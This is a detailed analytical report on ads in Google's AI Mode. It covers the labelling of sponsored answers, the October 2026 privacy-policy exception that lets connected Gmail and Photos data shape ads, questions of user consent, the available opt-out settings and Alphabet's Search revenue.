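A Highlighted Answer carries a "Sponsored" tag, so a careful reader can identify it as an ad. Kaziukenas argues, however, that an ad in the middle of a conversation influences how people read the rest of the answer. Debra Aho Williamson, chief analyst at Sonata Insights, noticed that the text under the coffeemaker ad seemed to be written by AI rather than the advertiser, and found this mix of paid and unpaid material troubling.

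Google presents the AI-written text as a safeguard, saying that an independent explanation of the product "ensures transparency and builds trust." Gemini's summary may well be more balanced than an advertiser's slogan, but it is independent only of the advertiser. Google writes it and usually earns money when someone clicks on the ad. A reader who has just read Gemini's descriptions of four coffeemakers has little reason to suspect that the fifth description, in the same style, serves a different purpose.

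Reed Donaldson, who works in business development at the marketing company QuinStreet, sees no cause for concern. Ads are everywhere, Donaldson says, and Google demotes those that are irrelevant or lead to a bad experience, so a product that meets a real need deserves its place. This is a good argument for showing relevant ads, but it doesn't address Williamson's complaint that readers might not be able to tell the ad from the advice. Matt Gilbert, the chief executive of the marketing company Partnerize, saw a precedent in the search engine Ask Jeeves's "Branded Response" ads of the early 2000s, but thought the stakes were higher now that AI increasingly shapes the decision itself.

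It can be unclear where a text-link ad ends, because the label sits above a passage that looks like the rest of the answer, with links in the running text. Schwartz thought these ads looked too much like unpaid results, but also doubted that they would get as many clicks as the usual format, because people tend not to click on links in AI answers. If that is right, blending ads into answers could cost Google money, which gives it a commercial reason to make them stand out.

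A test from October is the hardest to reconcile with Google's promise. *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces screenshots in which the line above a row of products can include both "Sponsored" and "All products." Schwartz, who has written more than 39,000 articles for a site about search engines, could not tell whether the items under "All products" were ads.

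The heading "All products" can be read in at least two ways. It may mark where the ads end and the unpaid listings begin, but then "all" is inaccurate because the sponsored products are left out. Or it may cover both paid and unpaid listings, in which case the heading is accurate but readers have to check each item for an ad label. The two readings differ most in one screenshot where "All products" is the only heading, because the row would contain no ads on the first reading but could contain several on the second.

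A Google spokesperson confirmed to Schwartz that the format was an experiment and said that shopping ads can appear alongside unpaid results in the same carousel. The spokesperson added, "All sponsored listings are labeled as 'Sponsored.'" The statement leaves open whether the label goes on each product or on a group of them. Schwartz could not work this out from screenshots, so even with every ad labeled, an expert was unsure which products were ads. The labels might have been easier to follow on the live page, and Google might drop the design after the test.

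Some evidence suggests that buying ads doesn't get a company cited as a source in AI Mode's answers. In SE Ranking's data, AI Mode cited only 11.53% of advertisers' websites for the same keyword, and only 1.95% of the exact pages. Advertisers also did no better than similar websites that hadn't advertised, although Search Engine Journal notes that SE Ranking gives too little detail to check that comparison. The study covered text ads in June, so it offers little evidence about paid entries within a list. For text ads, it suggests that advertisers haven't paid for the answer outside the "Sponsored" block.

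Even a perfect "Sponsored" label would show only that someone had paid for the ad. An ad for windproof coats that Google chose using a person's flight confirmation would carry the same label as one it showed to everybody who asked about coats.

### Whether people notice the ads or mind them

Google says its own research found that users are comfortable with the ads in AI Mode and consider them very relevant. The statement, as Rijo quotes it, does not include a sample size or describe what Google asked. In its May announcement, Google cites a survey by the polling firm Ipsos in which 75% of people reported making faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode. The survey covered 13,189 online shoppers in a range of countries, but all of them already used Google's AI search features for shopping, and the finding is about AI Mode, not its ads.

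Google's most specific claim is that people click on sponsored and unpaid items in AI Mode's product lists at similar rates. Google takes this as a sign that the ads are relevant, and it may be, since people who recognized and distrusted the ads would presumably click on them less. But the rates would also be similar if people didn't notice the label and treated every item alike. Click rates don't show whether someone who clicked on a coffeemaker knew it was an ad and liked it anyway, or thought AI Mode had recommended it. The figures also cover only product lists, and Schwartz questions whether the same is true of text links.

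Before Google had put any ads in AI Mode, Brian Tang and colleagues tested how people respond to labeled and unlabeled ads in a chatbot's answers. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), they built a chatbot that worked personalized product ads into its answers, and had 179 people use a version with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads. Participants had trouble detecting the ads and rated the answers with unlabeled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, however, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less.

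The chatbot in this study put ads in its own prose. Google's usual block of ads appears below the answer in AI Mode, with a visible boundary and a label, so people would probably find it much easier to spot. The text-link ads and Highlighted Answers are closer to what Tang and colleagues tested, since both read like the rest of the answer. Google labels these ads too, so the labeled version of the chatbot is the fair comparison. If the study's three groups were equal in size, each had only about 60 people, enough to detect a large difference between them but not a small one.

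How participants reacted to disclosure may be more relevant to Google than how hard the ads were to detect. They liked the answers, then objected when they found out what was in them. If AI Mode users respond the same way, their comfort with the ads today could partly depend on how much they have noticed. This applies especially to people with connected apps, who may recognize an ad without realizing that their email helped to choose it.

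## How email and photos can shape an ad

Google's new privacy policy lets Search use connected data for ads, but Google says it will not base ads directly on anyone's inbox or photo library. An email can still affect an ad indirectly if AI Mode uses it to write an answer, because Google then uses that answer to choose the ad.

### The rule since 2017

For more than a decade, Google openly scanned email to sell ads. It launched Gmail in 2004 as a free service and helped pay for it by showing ads on the topics people wrote about. In an example from the news agency AP, someone writing about running might see ads for Nike or Asics shoes. In 2014, Google added a sentence to its terms of service that began, "Our automated systems analyze your content (including e-mails)," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Privacy concerns?* The purposes it listed included "tailored advertising" and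 spam detection.

Google's scanning of Gmail to personalize ads brought lawsuits and steady criticism from privacy advocates, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole for using your Gmail* (2026). On June 23, 2017, Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, announced that Google would end the practice within months. Gmail content "will not be used or scanned for any ads personalization," she said, as quoted in TechRadar's *Google promises to stop scanning your inbox to serve up ads*. Gmail would still show ads, but Google would choose them using other data, such as people's searches and YouTube activity.

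Google also had a commercial reason to end the scans, since doing so could help it win more business customers. It had never scanned messages for ads in the paid version of Gmail that it sold to businesses, but Greene told the Financial Times that the difference between the free and paid versions confused business customers, as Fortune (2017) reported.

Google took longer to change its privacy policy. Pixel Envy's *Despite Announcing Otherwise, Google's Revised Privacy Policy Still Permits It to Mine* relays a report in The Outline by Paris Martineau, who found that the policy still allowed Google to use Gmail for ads after the announcement. A Google spokesperson told NBC that the company also extracted keywords from people's email for its machine learning programs and might analyze messages to customize search results. So the 2017 decision applied to ads and left other automated analysis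 of email in place.

In May 2021, at its I/O conference, Google said that it never uses content from Gmail, Photos or Drive for ads, according to MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026). The version of Google's privacy policy in force in July 2026 had the same rule with no exceptions. Elsewhere in the policy, Google said its automated systems analyze people's content to provide things like tailored search results and personalized ads, wording close to that of 2014. The specific rule about Drive, Gmail and Photos kept email out of ads, so any exception to it has a large effect.

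### What changed on October 16

Google changed three passages on ads between the October 1 and October 16 versions of its privacy policy. Ghedin quotes the old and new forms of the main rule. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* describes the other two changes, using Google's comparison of the versions.

| Subject | October 1 | October 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Content from Drive, Gmail and Photos | Google shows no personalized ads based on it | The same, except where a person has chosen to make this data "available to other Google services that support personalized ads" |
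| Access by Search and Gemini | No equivalent sentence | People may let Search or Gemini Apps access data from Photos, Gmail and Drive, and Search may process some of it to personalize content, including ads |
| What personalized ads draw on | "interests and activity" | "interests, activity, or personalized content from Google services" |

The exception depends on whether a person has shared data, so someone who connects Gmail to get better restaurant suggestions meets the condition even if they haven't agreed to ads.

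People can give both Search and the Gemini app access to their data, but Google names only Search as a service that may use the data for ads. HelenTech's *Google、プライバシーポリシーに例外を追加* (2026) ("Google adds an exception to its privacy policy") describes the same division in the Japanese version. But this gives Gemini app users little lasting protection, because the exception covers any Google service that supports personalized ads. If Google brought such ads to the app, it might not need to change the rule again.

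Ghedin finds the wording vague, "probably on purpose," and thinks sharing anything with Gemini or AI Mode makes it available for personalizing ads. That may be right for AI Mode. People can upload a picture from Google Photos to AI Mode without connecting the app, and it is unclear whether a single upload counts as making Photos data "available." The policy gives Personal Intelligence as its example of the exception, which suggests Google mainly had connected apps in mind.

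The rule also names only three apps. It covered Drive before anyone could connect Drive to Search, but it never covered Calendar or Wallet. Dobler's report of a test in October described ads that used hints from Calendar as well as from Gmail and Photos, and Google began connecting Wallet to AI Mode in November. Other Google rules may protect data from Calendar and Wallet.

The phrase "personalized content from Google services" may be the most important of the changes. It seems to include AI Mode answers that Google has tailored to one person. If so, Google can base an ad on such an answer even when the answer depended on an email.

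This is Google's first exception since it wrote the promise about inbox content into its policy. TechSpot writes that it appears to be the first time since 2017 that the policy has allowed inbox content to play a part in ads, but Martineau's finding means the policy also allowed this for a while after the 2017 announcement.

### What "not directly" rules out

In a statement that Ars Technica published on October 23, Google said connecting apps is entirely opt-in. It said it would keep showing ads relevant to the query, the context of the response and the person's interests, without basing them directly on the person's Gmail inbox or Photos library. Google had named the same three factors in March.

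Google repeats the assurance on its help page for connected apps and then qualifies it. Google says Search may refer to summaries, excerpts and inferences from a person's email and photos to personalize their experience, and adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads." An earlier version of the page, from when only paying subscribers could connect their apps, had no answer about ads.

Google's statement that ads are "not based directly on your inbox" is consistent with the help page, which shows that Google uses material drawn from the inbox rather than the inbox itself. But many people who read only the statement would think that their email has no effect on the ads they see.

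Using excerpts or summaries of emails can differ very little from using the emails themselves. An excerpt is a piece of the original, and Google says in its answers about training and human review that when an email is short or particularly relevant to the question, "the summary may just be the email." Google doesn't repeat this in its answer about ads, but if "summaries" means the same thing there, the ad system could receive an entire two-line hotel confirmation without Google having used the inbox "directly."

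The assurance excludes even less for photos, because almost any use of them for ads would be indirect. Google's ad auction depends on matching ads to what a search means, so software would normally have to turn a family picture into a description, such as "beach holiday with two small children," before the picture could help to choose an ad.

Before 2017, Google's software picked out the topics of people's emails and matched ads to them. If using extracted information counts as indirect, Google could have said that this system, which it gave up after years of criticism, used emails only indirectly. The new arrangement is better than the old one only if "directly" also covers the use of extracted information.

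A more favorable reading is that Google doesn't search whole inboxes for advertising material. The spokesperson's remark that Google is not scanning entire inboxes to feed its advertising profiles supports this. It would be an improvement on the practice before 2017, when Google scanned everyone's messages by default. AI Mode accesses only the email of people who have connected it, and selects only messages relevant to a question they have asked.

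But the few messages that AI Mode selects may be worth more to an advertiser than all the rest. Someone who asks about dinner on a trip has probably booked the trip, and the confirmation email gives the place and dates. In Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails*, written before the policy changed, Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that email shows travel plans, purchases and life events that often predict behavior better than browsing does.

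A language model can also draw conclusions that no single email contains. The same article cites a test by David Pierce of The Verge, who gave Spark, an AI agent from Google, access to Gmail. Spark worked out the dietary preferences of Pierce's wife, the exact ages of their two children and the names of the whole family. Pierce was testing an assistant, so his results are evidence of what Google's models can infer, not of what Google uses for ads. MindLounge argues that the real issue is these conclusions, more than the emails themselves. The help page supports that view by listing inferences among the things Google may use to show ads.

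### From a hotel booking to a restaurant ad

In Google's example of the new policy, someone asks Search about a recent hotel booking, and Search may use details from the confirmation email to suggest things to do nearby. The help page has a similar example about restaurants for an upcoming trip. Neither example includes an ad, although the policy sentence that the hotel example illustrates covers ads as well as other content.

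Suppose a woman has connected Gmail to Search, and her inbox contains a confirmation for a hotel room with a crib in Chicago's River North district. The day before she leaves, she asks AI Mode, "Where should we have dinner tomorrow?" It recommends several restaurants in River North with high chairs, and below the answer is an ad for a steakhouse in the same district.

| Step | What Google or a reporter has documented | What is inferred |
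|---|---|---|
| AI Mode finds the hotel confirmation | Google sends only relevant emails or photos to Gemini | That the system would judge this email relevant |
| Gemini takes details from it | Google describes using hotel and flight details, and restaurants from earlier trips | That it notes the crib as well as the address |
| AI Mode writes the answer | Google describes recommending restaurants close to the hotel | That the answer names the district |
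| Google looks for suitable ads | Google says ads are relevant to the query, the context of the response and the person's interests | That the words "River North" in the answer help to select the ad |
| The steakhouse ad appears | The policy permits the use of connected data; Dobler reported a test | That Google chose this ad because of the email |
| Google saves the conversation | AI Mode answers become part of Search Services History, Google's saved record of searches | That the saved record includes the crib |

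Gizbot reports that relevant emails are selected, and Google's help page describes most of the steps from email to answer. The link between the answer and the ad is much less certain, because Google has described this kind of matching in detail only for AI Overviews. Nobody outside Google appears to have traced a real ad back to an email.

Information from the hotel booking could reach the ad in two ways. The first is through the answer. Digital Trends, as quoted by Slashdot, says the inbox shapes the answer, "which, in turn, shapes the ads." In that case the ad system would need only the text that the woman can see, and she could work out from "River North" and "high chairs" in the answer why she was seeing the steakhouse ad.

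The help page's wording would also allow the ad system to receive details that AI Mode left out of its answer, if the "same info" that Search uses to personalize an answer can help choose the ad. For example, the ad system might use what the woman paid for the room to favor an expensive restaurant. She couldn't tell from the page if this had happened, and Google hasn't said that it does this.

### Testing the assurance on three ads

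The woman might see ads other than the one for the steakhouse. Google's rules for each ad depend on how much her email influenced it.

If the ad below the answer is for an app that books restaurant tables, it may have nothing to do with her email, because Google could show it to anyone who asked where to have dinner. Google says, in its explanation of ads on other companies' sites and apps, that ads may still use the current search terms and a general location when someone has turned off personalized ads. Both the old and the new privacy policy allow this, and an ad chosen this way is not based on her inbox in any sense.

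The steakhouse ad is different because she never mentioned River North. Without the hotel confirmation, AI Mode would have had no basis for recommending that district, and the ad would have had nothing to match. Google could argue that it based the ad on the answer and not on the email. But under its rules for publishers, an ad is personalized even if past data only influenced the choice, so the most natural reading of the old policy is that it excluded this ad. The new policy allows it, either as "personalized content from Google services" or under the exception for data that people have shared. The ad is also compatible with the statement to Ars Technica, since the email affected the ad only through the answer.

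A week later, back at home, the woman sees an ad for a travel stroller while watching YouTube. She has never searched for strollers, but Google may have stored the conclusion that she travels with a small child. Many people would find this the most troubling case, because the ad is unrelated to anything she has just asked and she would be unlikely to connect it with a hotel booking.

Fast Company Middle East described most of this route before the policy changed. Answers in AI Mode become part of Search Services History, and Google says in a support document that this history helps provide personalized recommendations and ads. Google also says in its help for advertising settings that saved activity can be used for both. Activity on one Google service can affect the ads a person sees on another, and Google's privacy policy gives the example of someone who searches for mountain bikes and then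 sees ads for sports equipment on YouTube.

At that time Google denied that it was doing this with connected data. When Fast Company Middle East asked whether Personal Intelligence was helping to target ads anywhere else, such as in regular searches, Google spokesperson Allie Bodack replied, "that's not the case today," but did not rule it out for the future. Lena Cohen, a staff technologist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, called it "unacceptable" that it took a journalist's question to find out how people's email might or might not be linked to ad targeting.

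Google has since answered part of Cohen's complaint by changing its policy and its help page, but it's still unclear whether they allow the stroller ad. Several passages seem to permit it. The policy allows personalized ads based on interests and activity, and the help page lists inferences among the information Google may use. Google denies scanning entire inboxes, but that wouldn't rule out the ad either, because a profile could build up gradually from the few emails that AI Mode reads for each answer.

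Other passages suggest a narrower use. The policy names Search as the service that may process connected data for ads, and it is unclear whether that includes ads on YouTube. Digital Trends also reports that, according to Google, the personalized ads match the topic of the question and answer, which would rule out an unrelated ad a week later. But Google may have been describing only the ads it shows beside an answer. It doesn't appear to have said directly that it does not store inferences from connected apps for later ads.

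The stroller case also shows why it would be difficult to catch Google breaking its rules. The woman might have seen the ad because she had looked at a stroller on a shop's website, because Google shows it to most people in her age group, or because she had typed "with a toddler" in her AI Mode question. An outside researcher could get better evidence by setting up pairs of accounts with the same searches and settings, putting a booking with a crib in only one inbox in each pair, and comparing the ads over several weeks. The experiment would need many pairs, because the ads that two similar people see also differ by chance.

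### Sensitive subjects

Google says it keeps sensitive categories, such as race, religion, sexual orientation and health, out of personalized advertising. The rule was in the July policy, and Google repeats it on the help page for connected apps. In principle, Google may use a hotel confirmation, but not a message from an oncologist, to choose an ad.

The rule applies only to ads, so Google may still use the oncologist's message to help AI Mode answer a question about what to pack for a hospital stay. It would then have to keep ads from drawing on the message, whether through the answer or through anything Google stored. Google hasn't explained how it does this.

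Indirect use makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose the woman traveling to Chicago has years of receipts from a kosher butcher in her inbox. AI Mode might sensibly recommend kosher restaurants, and Google might match that answer with an ad for one of them. If she had typed "kosher" herself, the ad would match her question, but here the word came from her email, so Google would in effect be using her probable religion to choose an ad.

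The rule should exclude that ad, since Google would not have shown it without evidence of her religion. Google might reply that it matched the ad to the subject of the answer and never put her in a religious category. Its statement somewhat supports this defense, because it lists the context of the response separately from the user's interests. The texts don't settle which view is right. Google could avoid the problem by removing sensitive details from an answer before it looks for ads.

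The list of categories is also open-ended, because Google introduces its examples with "such as." A reader can't tell whether it includes pregnancy, divorce or debt, all of which may be obvious from an inbox. Google's general policy doesn't name finances, but *How Gmail ads work*, which covers ads inside Gmail, adds some sensitive financial matters to the list. Whether the same protection applies in AI Mode matters more now that people can connect Wallet.

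### What advertisers receive

Google chooses which ad to show, so a company can benefit from someone's email without seeing it. According to the help page, advertisers get no access to the inbox or to Photos. Google also says in its policy that it does not give advertisers information that personally identifies someone, such as a name or email address, unless the person asks it to. In Google's example, if someone taps the call button in a flower shop's ad, Google connects the call and may share their phone number.

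These assurances cover what Google shares, but the advertiser can also learn something from a click. According to the policy, Google uses data about the ads people interact with, including related Search activity, to help advertisers measure their campaigns. Google also lets specific partners collect information from a person's browser or device for advertising and measurement, using their own cookies or similar technologies. When the woman clicks on the steakhouse ad, the restaurant's owner can see that a visitor to its website came from an ad. If she then reserves a table, the restaurant has her name and may be able to connect it with the click.

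The steakhouse's owner couldn't learn from any of this that Google had read a hotel confirmation. Google's reports wouldn't show whether the click came from AI Mode or an ordinary search. The owner might guess that the woman was visiting Chicago, but could guess the same about many other customers.

An advertiser can learn more from a click when Google shows the ad only to a narrow group of people and the advertiser knows what they have in common. If a stroller company knew that Google was showing its ad only to parents of toddlers, it could conclude that almost everyone who clicked had a toddler. In the automated campaigns that Google favors for AI Mode, Google's system does most of the matching between ads and people, and the advertiser may never learn why it chose a particular person. This gives people some protection from advertisers, but it also makes it harder for anyone outside Google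 to find out whether an email influenced an ad.

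## What users agreed to and what they can switch off

Google's main defense of the new ads is that nobody has to connect an app. This defense is sound if people chose to connect, knew what Google would do with their data, and can withdraw without losing much. Nearly everyone who connected an app chose to. But those who connected before October 16, 2026, had good reason to believe their email would not affect ads, and disconnecting doesn't delete what Google has already saved.

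### What one connection covers

People connect Google Workspace as a whole, not just Gmail. In an April copy of its help page, Google says the connection starts with Gmail and will later include apps such as Calendar and Drive. Someone who clicked "Connect" that month to let AI Mode find a flight confirmation therefore also agreed in advance to share their calendar and documents. Google announced the Drive connection in November, and it is unclear whether people who had already connected Workspace must approve it separately. The permission applies to Maps, Shopping and the other Search services as well as AI Mode. Google Photos has its own "Connect" button.

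Under the April rules, people could connect apps only if they had turned on Web & App Activity, which saves their searches, and Search personalization. Google is gradually replacing these with two new settings for its Search services, Search Services History and Personalized Recommendations. According to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*, the new settings follow people's most recent choices in the old ones, so people who had connected an app will normally find both turned on.

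Search Services History includes people's searches, AI Mode's answers, information from sites they visit through Search, and their general location. Depending on a person's settings, it may now also include uploaded files, pictures taken with Google Lens, and recordings of voice searches. Google also uses this history to train its AI models.

Human reviewers see some of the data AI Mode processes. They judge whether answers were inaccurate, harmful or low quality, and suggest better ones. Google says this data includes users' questions, AI Mode's answers, and summaries, excerpts and inferences from users' email. It says a short email may appear in full. Reviewers see descriptions of photos, but they see the photos themselves only if the user submits feedback or Google is dealing with abuse or harm. By November, reviewers were also seeing data from Ask Maps, a Google Maps feature that answers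 questions in conversation.

Google says it does not train its models directly on anyone's inbox or photo library, but it does train them on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that AI Mode draws from those sources. Before training or human review, Google takes steps to reduce the personal information in the data, and it disconnects what reviewers see from the person's account. But an excerpt about an unusual illness or a family dispute might still identify someone, even without a name.

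Google advises people not to connect apps containing personal or confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see or a model to learn from. Taken literally, this rules out most inboxes. Google describes no way to connect only part of an inbox, so someone who connects theirs for help with travel plans also connects the messages from their doctor and bank.

### Whether people chose to connect

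Google has a good case that people chose to use Personal Intelligence, because its connections are off until someone turns them on and AI Mode works without them. Google says the card that introduces Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app offers "Don't connect" alongside "Connect all" and "Choose apps."

Some writers think the choice is less deliberate than this suggests. Ghedin argues that Google nags people to try its AI products so often that they can easily share something without noticing. In *Google Can Now Use Your Photos And Drive Data*, Bonnett (2026) worries about people who accept a quick prompt to find a flight or summarize a document, unaware that the data may also be used for ads. Someone who clicks "Agree" in a hurry has still chosen to connect, so Bonnett's point is mainly about what people understood. Bonnett also seems to overstate the policy by suggesting that a spreadsheet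 opened with Gemini could affect ads, since Google names only Search as a service that may use such data for ads.

People can also give Search a photo without connecting anything. Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* says that if someone searches a picture from their library with Google Lens, the results may become part of their Search history, "which may be used for ads." Declining to connect Photos therefore protects the rest of the library, but not a picture the person searches with.

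A bigger weakness in the defense is that Google offers the answers and the ads together. It describes no setting that lets AI Mode use Gmail for answers but not for ads. Sattelberg writes that people can't opt out "with disabling Personal Intelligence," apparently meaning "without." That may be too pessimistic, because turning off ad personalization could have much the same effect as opting out, but Google hasn't explained how that setting applies to an answer based on someone's email.

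### What people knew before October 16

The argument that users opted in is weakest for people who connected Gmail between March 17, when Google opened the feature to free users in the United States, and October 16, when the new policy took effect. Google told a trade site in March that connected users were seeing no ads in AI Mode. Probably few of them read that, but they could have looked for ads and found none.

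The April help page didn't mention ads either, though it explained training and human review at length and warned about both. It still described the feature as being for paying subscribers, so Google may have been slow to update it after the March launch. But Google's privacy policy ruled out personalized ads based on Gmail, Drive or Photos, and a June copy of its *Your ads, your choice* said the company never used content from those apps "for ad purposes."

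PhoneArena's *Google Search's AI Mode just got a new superpower* gave readers much the same impression, saying that Google promised not to use their personal data to show them ads or to train its public AI models. The part about training was misleading, given what Google says about summaries and excerpts. This makes the article weak evidence of what Google promised, but it shows what an ordinary reader might have believed when connecting an app.

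At least one article, in Fast Company Middle East, warned that Google would not rule out using connected data for ads in the future. Its author, Jared Newman, called the privacy policy "at least clear" on the subject and suggested watching for changes. Readers of the article knew that the rules might change, but that is different from agreeing to the change.

People who let strangers read excerpts of their email may still object to Google using their information to choose ads. They may accept human review because it improves the answers, whereas the ads mainly benefit Google and its advertisers. Sood (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Google makes a privacy policy exception*, noting that people who are comfortable with Google using their information to answer a question may not want it used to choose their ads. Google could argue that these people had already accepted something more intrusive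 than an ad for a restaurant near their hotel, and some of them probably agree.

Someone who connected Gmail in April meets the new rule's condition because of that choice, which had nothing to do with ads until six months later.

### Whether Google told existing users

There is no report that Google notified people who had already connected their apps, or asked them to choose again. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* cites an October 23 report in The Verge that these people may now see ads based on the content of their email and photos. So the new rule apparently applies to existing connections without any further action from the user.

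Google also appears to have given no prominent notice, since the policy had been in force for a week when Android Authority spotted the new wording. If Google had emailed everyone with a connected inbox, someone would probably have posted about it sooner. Bonnett calls the exception "quietly-added," and Shah writes that most people wouldn't have agreed to it "if Google had actually asked." But neither writer mentions asking Google whether it had notified users, and a small notice in people's account settings could have gone unreported.

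In a comparable case, Google says it will ask people's permission again before it shares media from their Search history with outside reviewers. It could have done the same for ads, for example by not using connected data in them until each person had confirmed the connection.

It is also unclear how the new rule affects data from before October 16. Suppose a man asked AI Mode in June about restaurants near a hotel, and the answer drew on his email. That answer may still be in his Search Services History, which Google uses to personalize ads. Google's policy at the time kept Gmail content out of ads, but the company doesn't appear to have said that it excludes answers from that period.

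### The pop-ups of November

People who connect an app now are in a better position, because they can read on Google's help page that their information may be used for ads. But they may not read the page first. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence*, reported on November 6 that Google was showing pop-ups in AI Mode with the heading "Supercharge Search with Personal Intelligence" and a button to continue. Sachin Patel, who had posted a screenshot of the pop-up, thought Google wanted people to connect more of their apps.

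The pop-up text that Schwartz quotes does not mention ads, although the pop-up appeared three weeks after the policy changed. In it, Google encourages people to connect by inviting them to make Search "uniquely yours," says it will do so "while safeguarding your info," and adds, "You're in control and can change this anytime." A later screen may mention ads, since the button leads to the settings. Schwartz thought the pop-up "a bit extreme," though Google had done similar things before.

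A summary at the top of Google's page about Gemini in Photos says that personal data in Google Photos "is never used for ads." The exception for people who connect Photos to Search comes further down, under the heading "Never used for Ads." The page as a whole is accurate, but people who read only the summary will miss the exception.

### What each setting does

People can limit the use of their email for ads in four ways. None of them removes ads from AI Mode.

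#### Disconnecting Workspace and Photos

The most direct step is to disconnect the apps. Shah gives the route from any Google page:

1. Click the profile icon and choose "Manage your Google account."
2. Open "Data & privacy," then "Personalization settings."
3. Click "Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services."
4. Under "Additional Personal Intelligence," choose "Connected Content Apps."
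5. Click "Connected" next to Google Workspace and Google Photos.

Ghedin looked for this screen and couldn't find it, perhaps because everything in the account was already off. Another possible reason is that Google is still rolling out the new settings, so some people may see the older ones.

Search then stops reading the person's email and photos, so they lose help that depends on those, such as a restaurant suggestion near a hotel they haven't named. AI Mode can still tailor answers to their past searches, so Shah goes too far in saying that people will no longer see personalized results there.

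Disconnecting doesn't delete the data that Google has already saved. Shah found that people who disconnect see a warning that Google can still use their existing data, including for ads. According to Google, deleting the original email doesn't remove anything from Search Services History either. If the woman with the Chicago hotel booking deleted the confirmation from Gmail, AI Mode's answer about River North would stay in her history.

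Disconnecting apps from Search doesn't disconnect them from the Gemini app. Shah says that data from Gemini isn't used for ads. Google has since announced that people will be able to connect the Gemini app to AI Mode, and it is unclear whether chats they share this way could influence ads.

#### Turning off Personalized Recommendations

Turning off Personalized Recommendations affects far more of Search. Google gives the example of someone who often searches for tennis. While the setting is on, Search ranks tennis results higher for them, and AI Mode may explain physics using a tennis ball. Turning it off removes this tailoring, along with news feeds built around their interests. Shah notes that Search can still use their location, age and previous searches, so the results won't be completely generic.

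Sood presents this setting as an alternative to disconnecting the apps. That is probably right, since the April help page required Search personalization to be on before AI Mode could use Gmail. But the setting may not stop personalized ads, because Google manages recommendations and saved history separately and lists ads as another use of the history. Someone who turns off only the recommendations may get less personalized answers but still see ads influenced by their saved searches.

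#### Turning off ad personalization

People can turn off all ad personalization in their data and privacy settings. In its policy on other companies' sites and apps, Google says it then stops using the person's interests, search history and browsing history to choose ads, but can still use their information to measure how well ads work and to prevent fraud. If the same rules apply in AI Mode, the person loses only the chance of more relevant ads, and AI Mode can still use their email for answers.

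Turning off ad personalization could be the best option for people who like Personal Intelligence but don't want it to affect ads. But Google could still match an ad, like the one for the steakhouse, to an answer that came from an email. The setting should block that ad if Google counts it as personalized, but not if Google treats it as a contextual ad that suits the answer on the page. Google hasn't said which it does, so it is unclear whether the setting fully stops a person's email from affecting the ads.

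People who keep personalized ads can still use My Ad Center, Google's page for managing ads, to limit ads about alcohol, dating, gambling, weight loss, and pregnancy and parenting. The pregnancy and parenting option might reduce ads for strollers. It also suggests that Google does not treat pregnancy as one of the sensitive categories it keeps out of personalized ads for everyone, since the option would then be less necessary.

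#### Deleting Search Services History

Deleting Search Services History removes the saved answers that remain after someone disconnects an app. People can delete everything, delete particular items, or have Google delete their history automatically. Selecting items is difficult because a person has to remember which answers used their email. Deleting everything also removes the record of their past searches and AI Mode answers, which leaves Google with less information for making useful recommendations.

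Deleting past activity doesn't stop Google from saving new activity. People have to turn the setting off to stop that, and Google offers to delete past activity at the same time. With the setting off, Google will not use their future activity to train its generative AI models unless they submit feedback. Deleting the history probably doesn't undo earlier training or review, because Google has already separated that data from the account.

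| Setting | Removes ads from AI Mode | Removes ad personalization | What can still reach an ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect Workspace and Photos | No | No | Saved answers that used email or photos |
| Turn off Personalized Recommendations | No | Probably not | Saved history |
| Turn off ad personalization | No | Yes | The current question, general location and possibly a tailored answer |
| Delete Search Services History | No | No | New answers that use connected apps |

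Someone who wants to keep their email out of ads as far as possible would need to disconnect the apps, delete their AI Mode history and turn off ad personalization. Disconnecting the apps first makes sense because AI Mode could otherwise add new answers based on email to the history. Turning off ad personalization keeps Google from personalizing ads with anything it might have stored elsewhere. The person would still see contextual ads.

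### Whether subscribers see the ads

It is unclear whether paying for AI Pro or AI Ultra removes the ads, because Google doesn't say in its explanations of the new rule whether subscribers are exempt. The rule about connected data doesn't depend on whether someone pays. A subscriber who wants to be sure would have to use the same settings as everyone else.

### The cost of withdrawing

Most people give up fairly little by disconnecting their apps. It takes a few minutes, is free and doesn't block access to AI Mode. The woman going to Chicago could type "near my hotel in River North" herself and get many of the same suggestions. Someone who relies on AI Mode to search years of receipts and bookings would lose more, because they would have to go back to finding them by hand.

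Withdrawing wouldn't necessarily change the ads much, either. If she types "River North," Google can show her the steakhouse ad as a contextual ad, without using her inbox. But she would decide what to reveal with each question, and the rest of her booking details, including the crib and the room price, would stay in Gmail.

But people will go to this trouble only if they know about the ads. Someone who connected Gmail in April and hasn't followed the news since has no obvious reason to open a settings page, and their inbox will stay connected until they do.

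## Why Google wants these ads, and what rival assistants do

Search ads are Google's largest source of income, and in 2026 that income began to grow more slowly. The company said lower earnings from AI Mode were one reason and that it would show more ads there. Other companies also have to pay for their AI assistants' answers, but not all of them have turned to ads.

### The slowdown in Search revenue

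Alphabet, Google's parent company, includes ads in some other services, such as Gmail, Maps and Google Play, in its reported Search revenue. Pichai said in the *Q4 earnings call* that growth in this revenue was still accelerating at the end of 2025, when it reached 17%. The figures for 2026 come from Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), AllMind's transcript of the July call (2026), and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

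| Quarter of 2026 | Search and other revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Effect of exchange rates on growth in Alphabet's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $60.4 billion | 19% | Added about 3 points |
| Second | $63.3 billion | 17% | Added about 1 point |
| Third | $63.35 billion | 12% | Alphabet expected a slight reduction |

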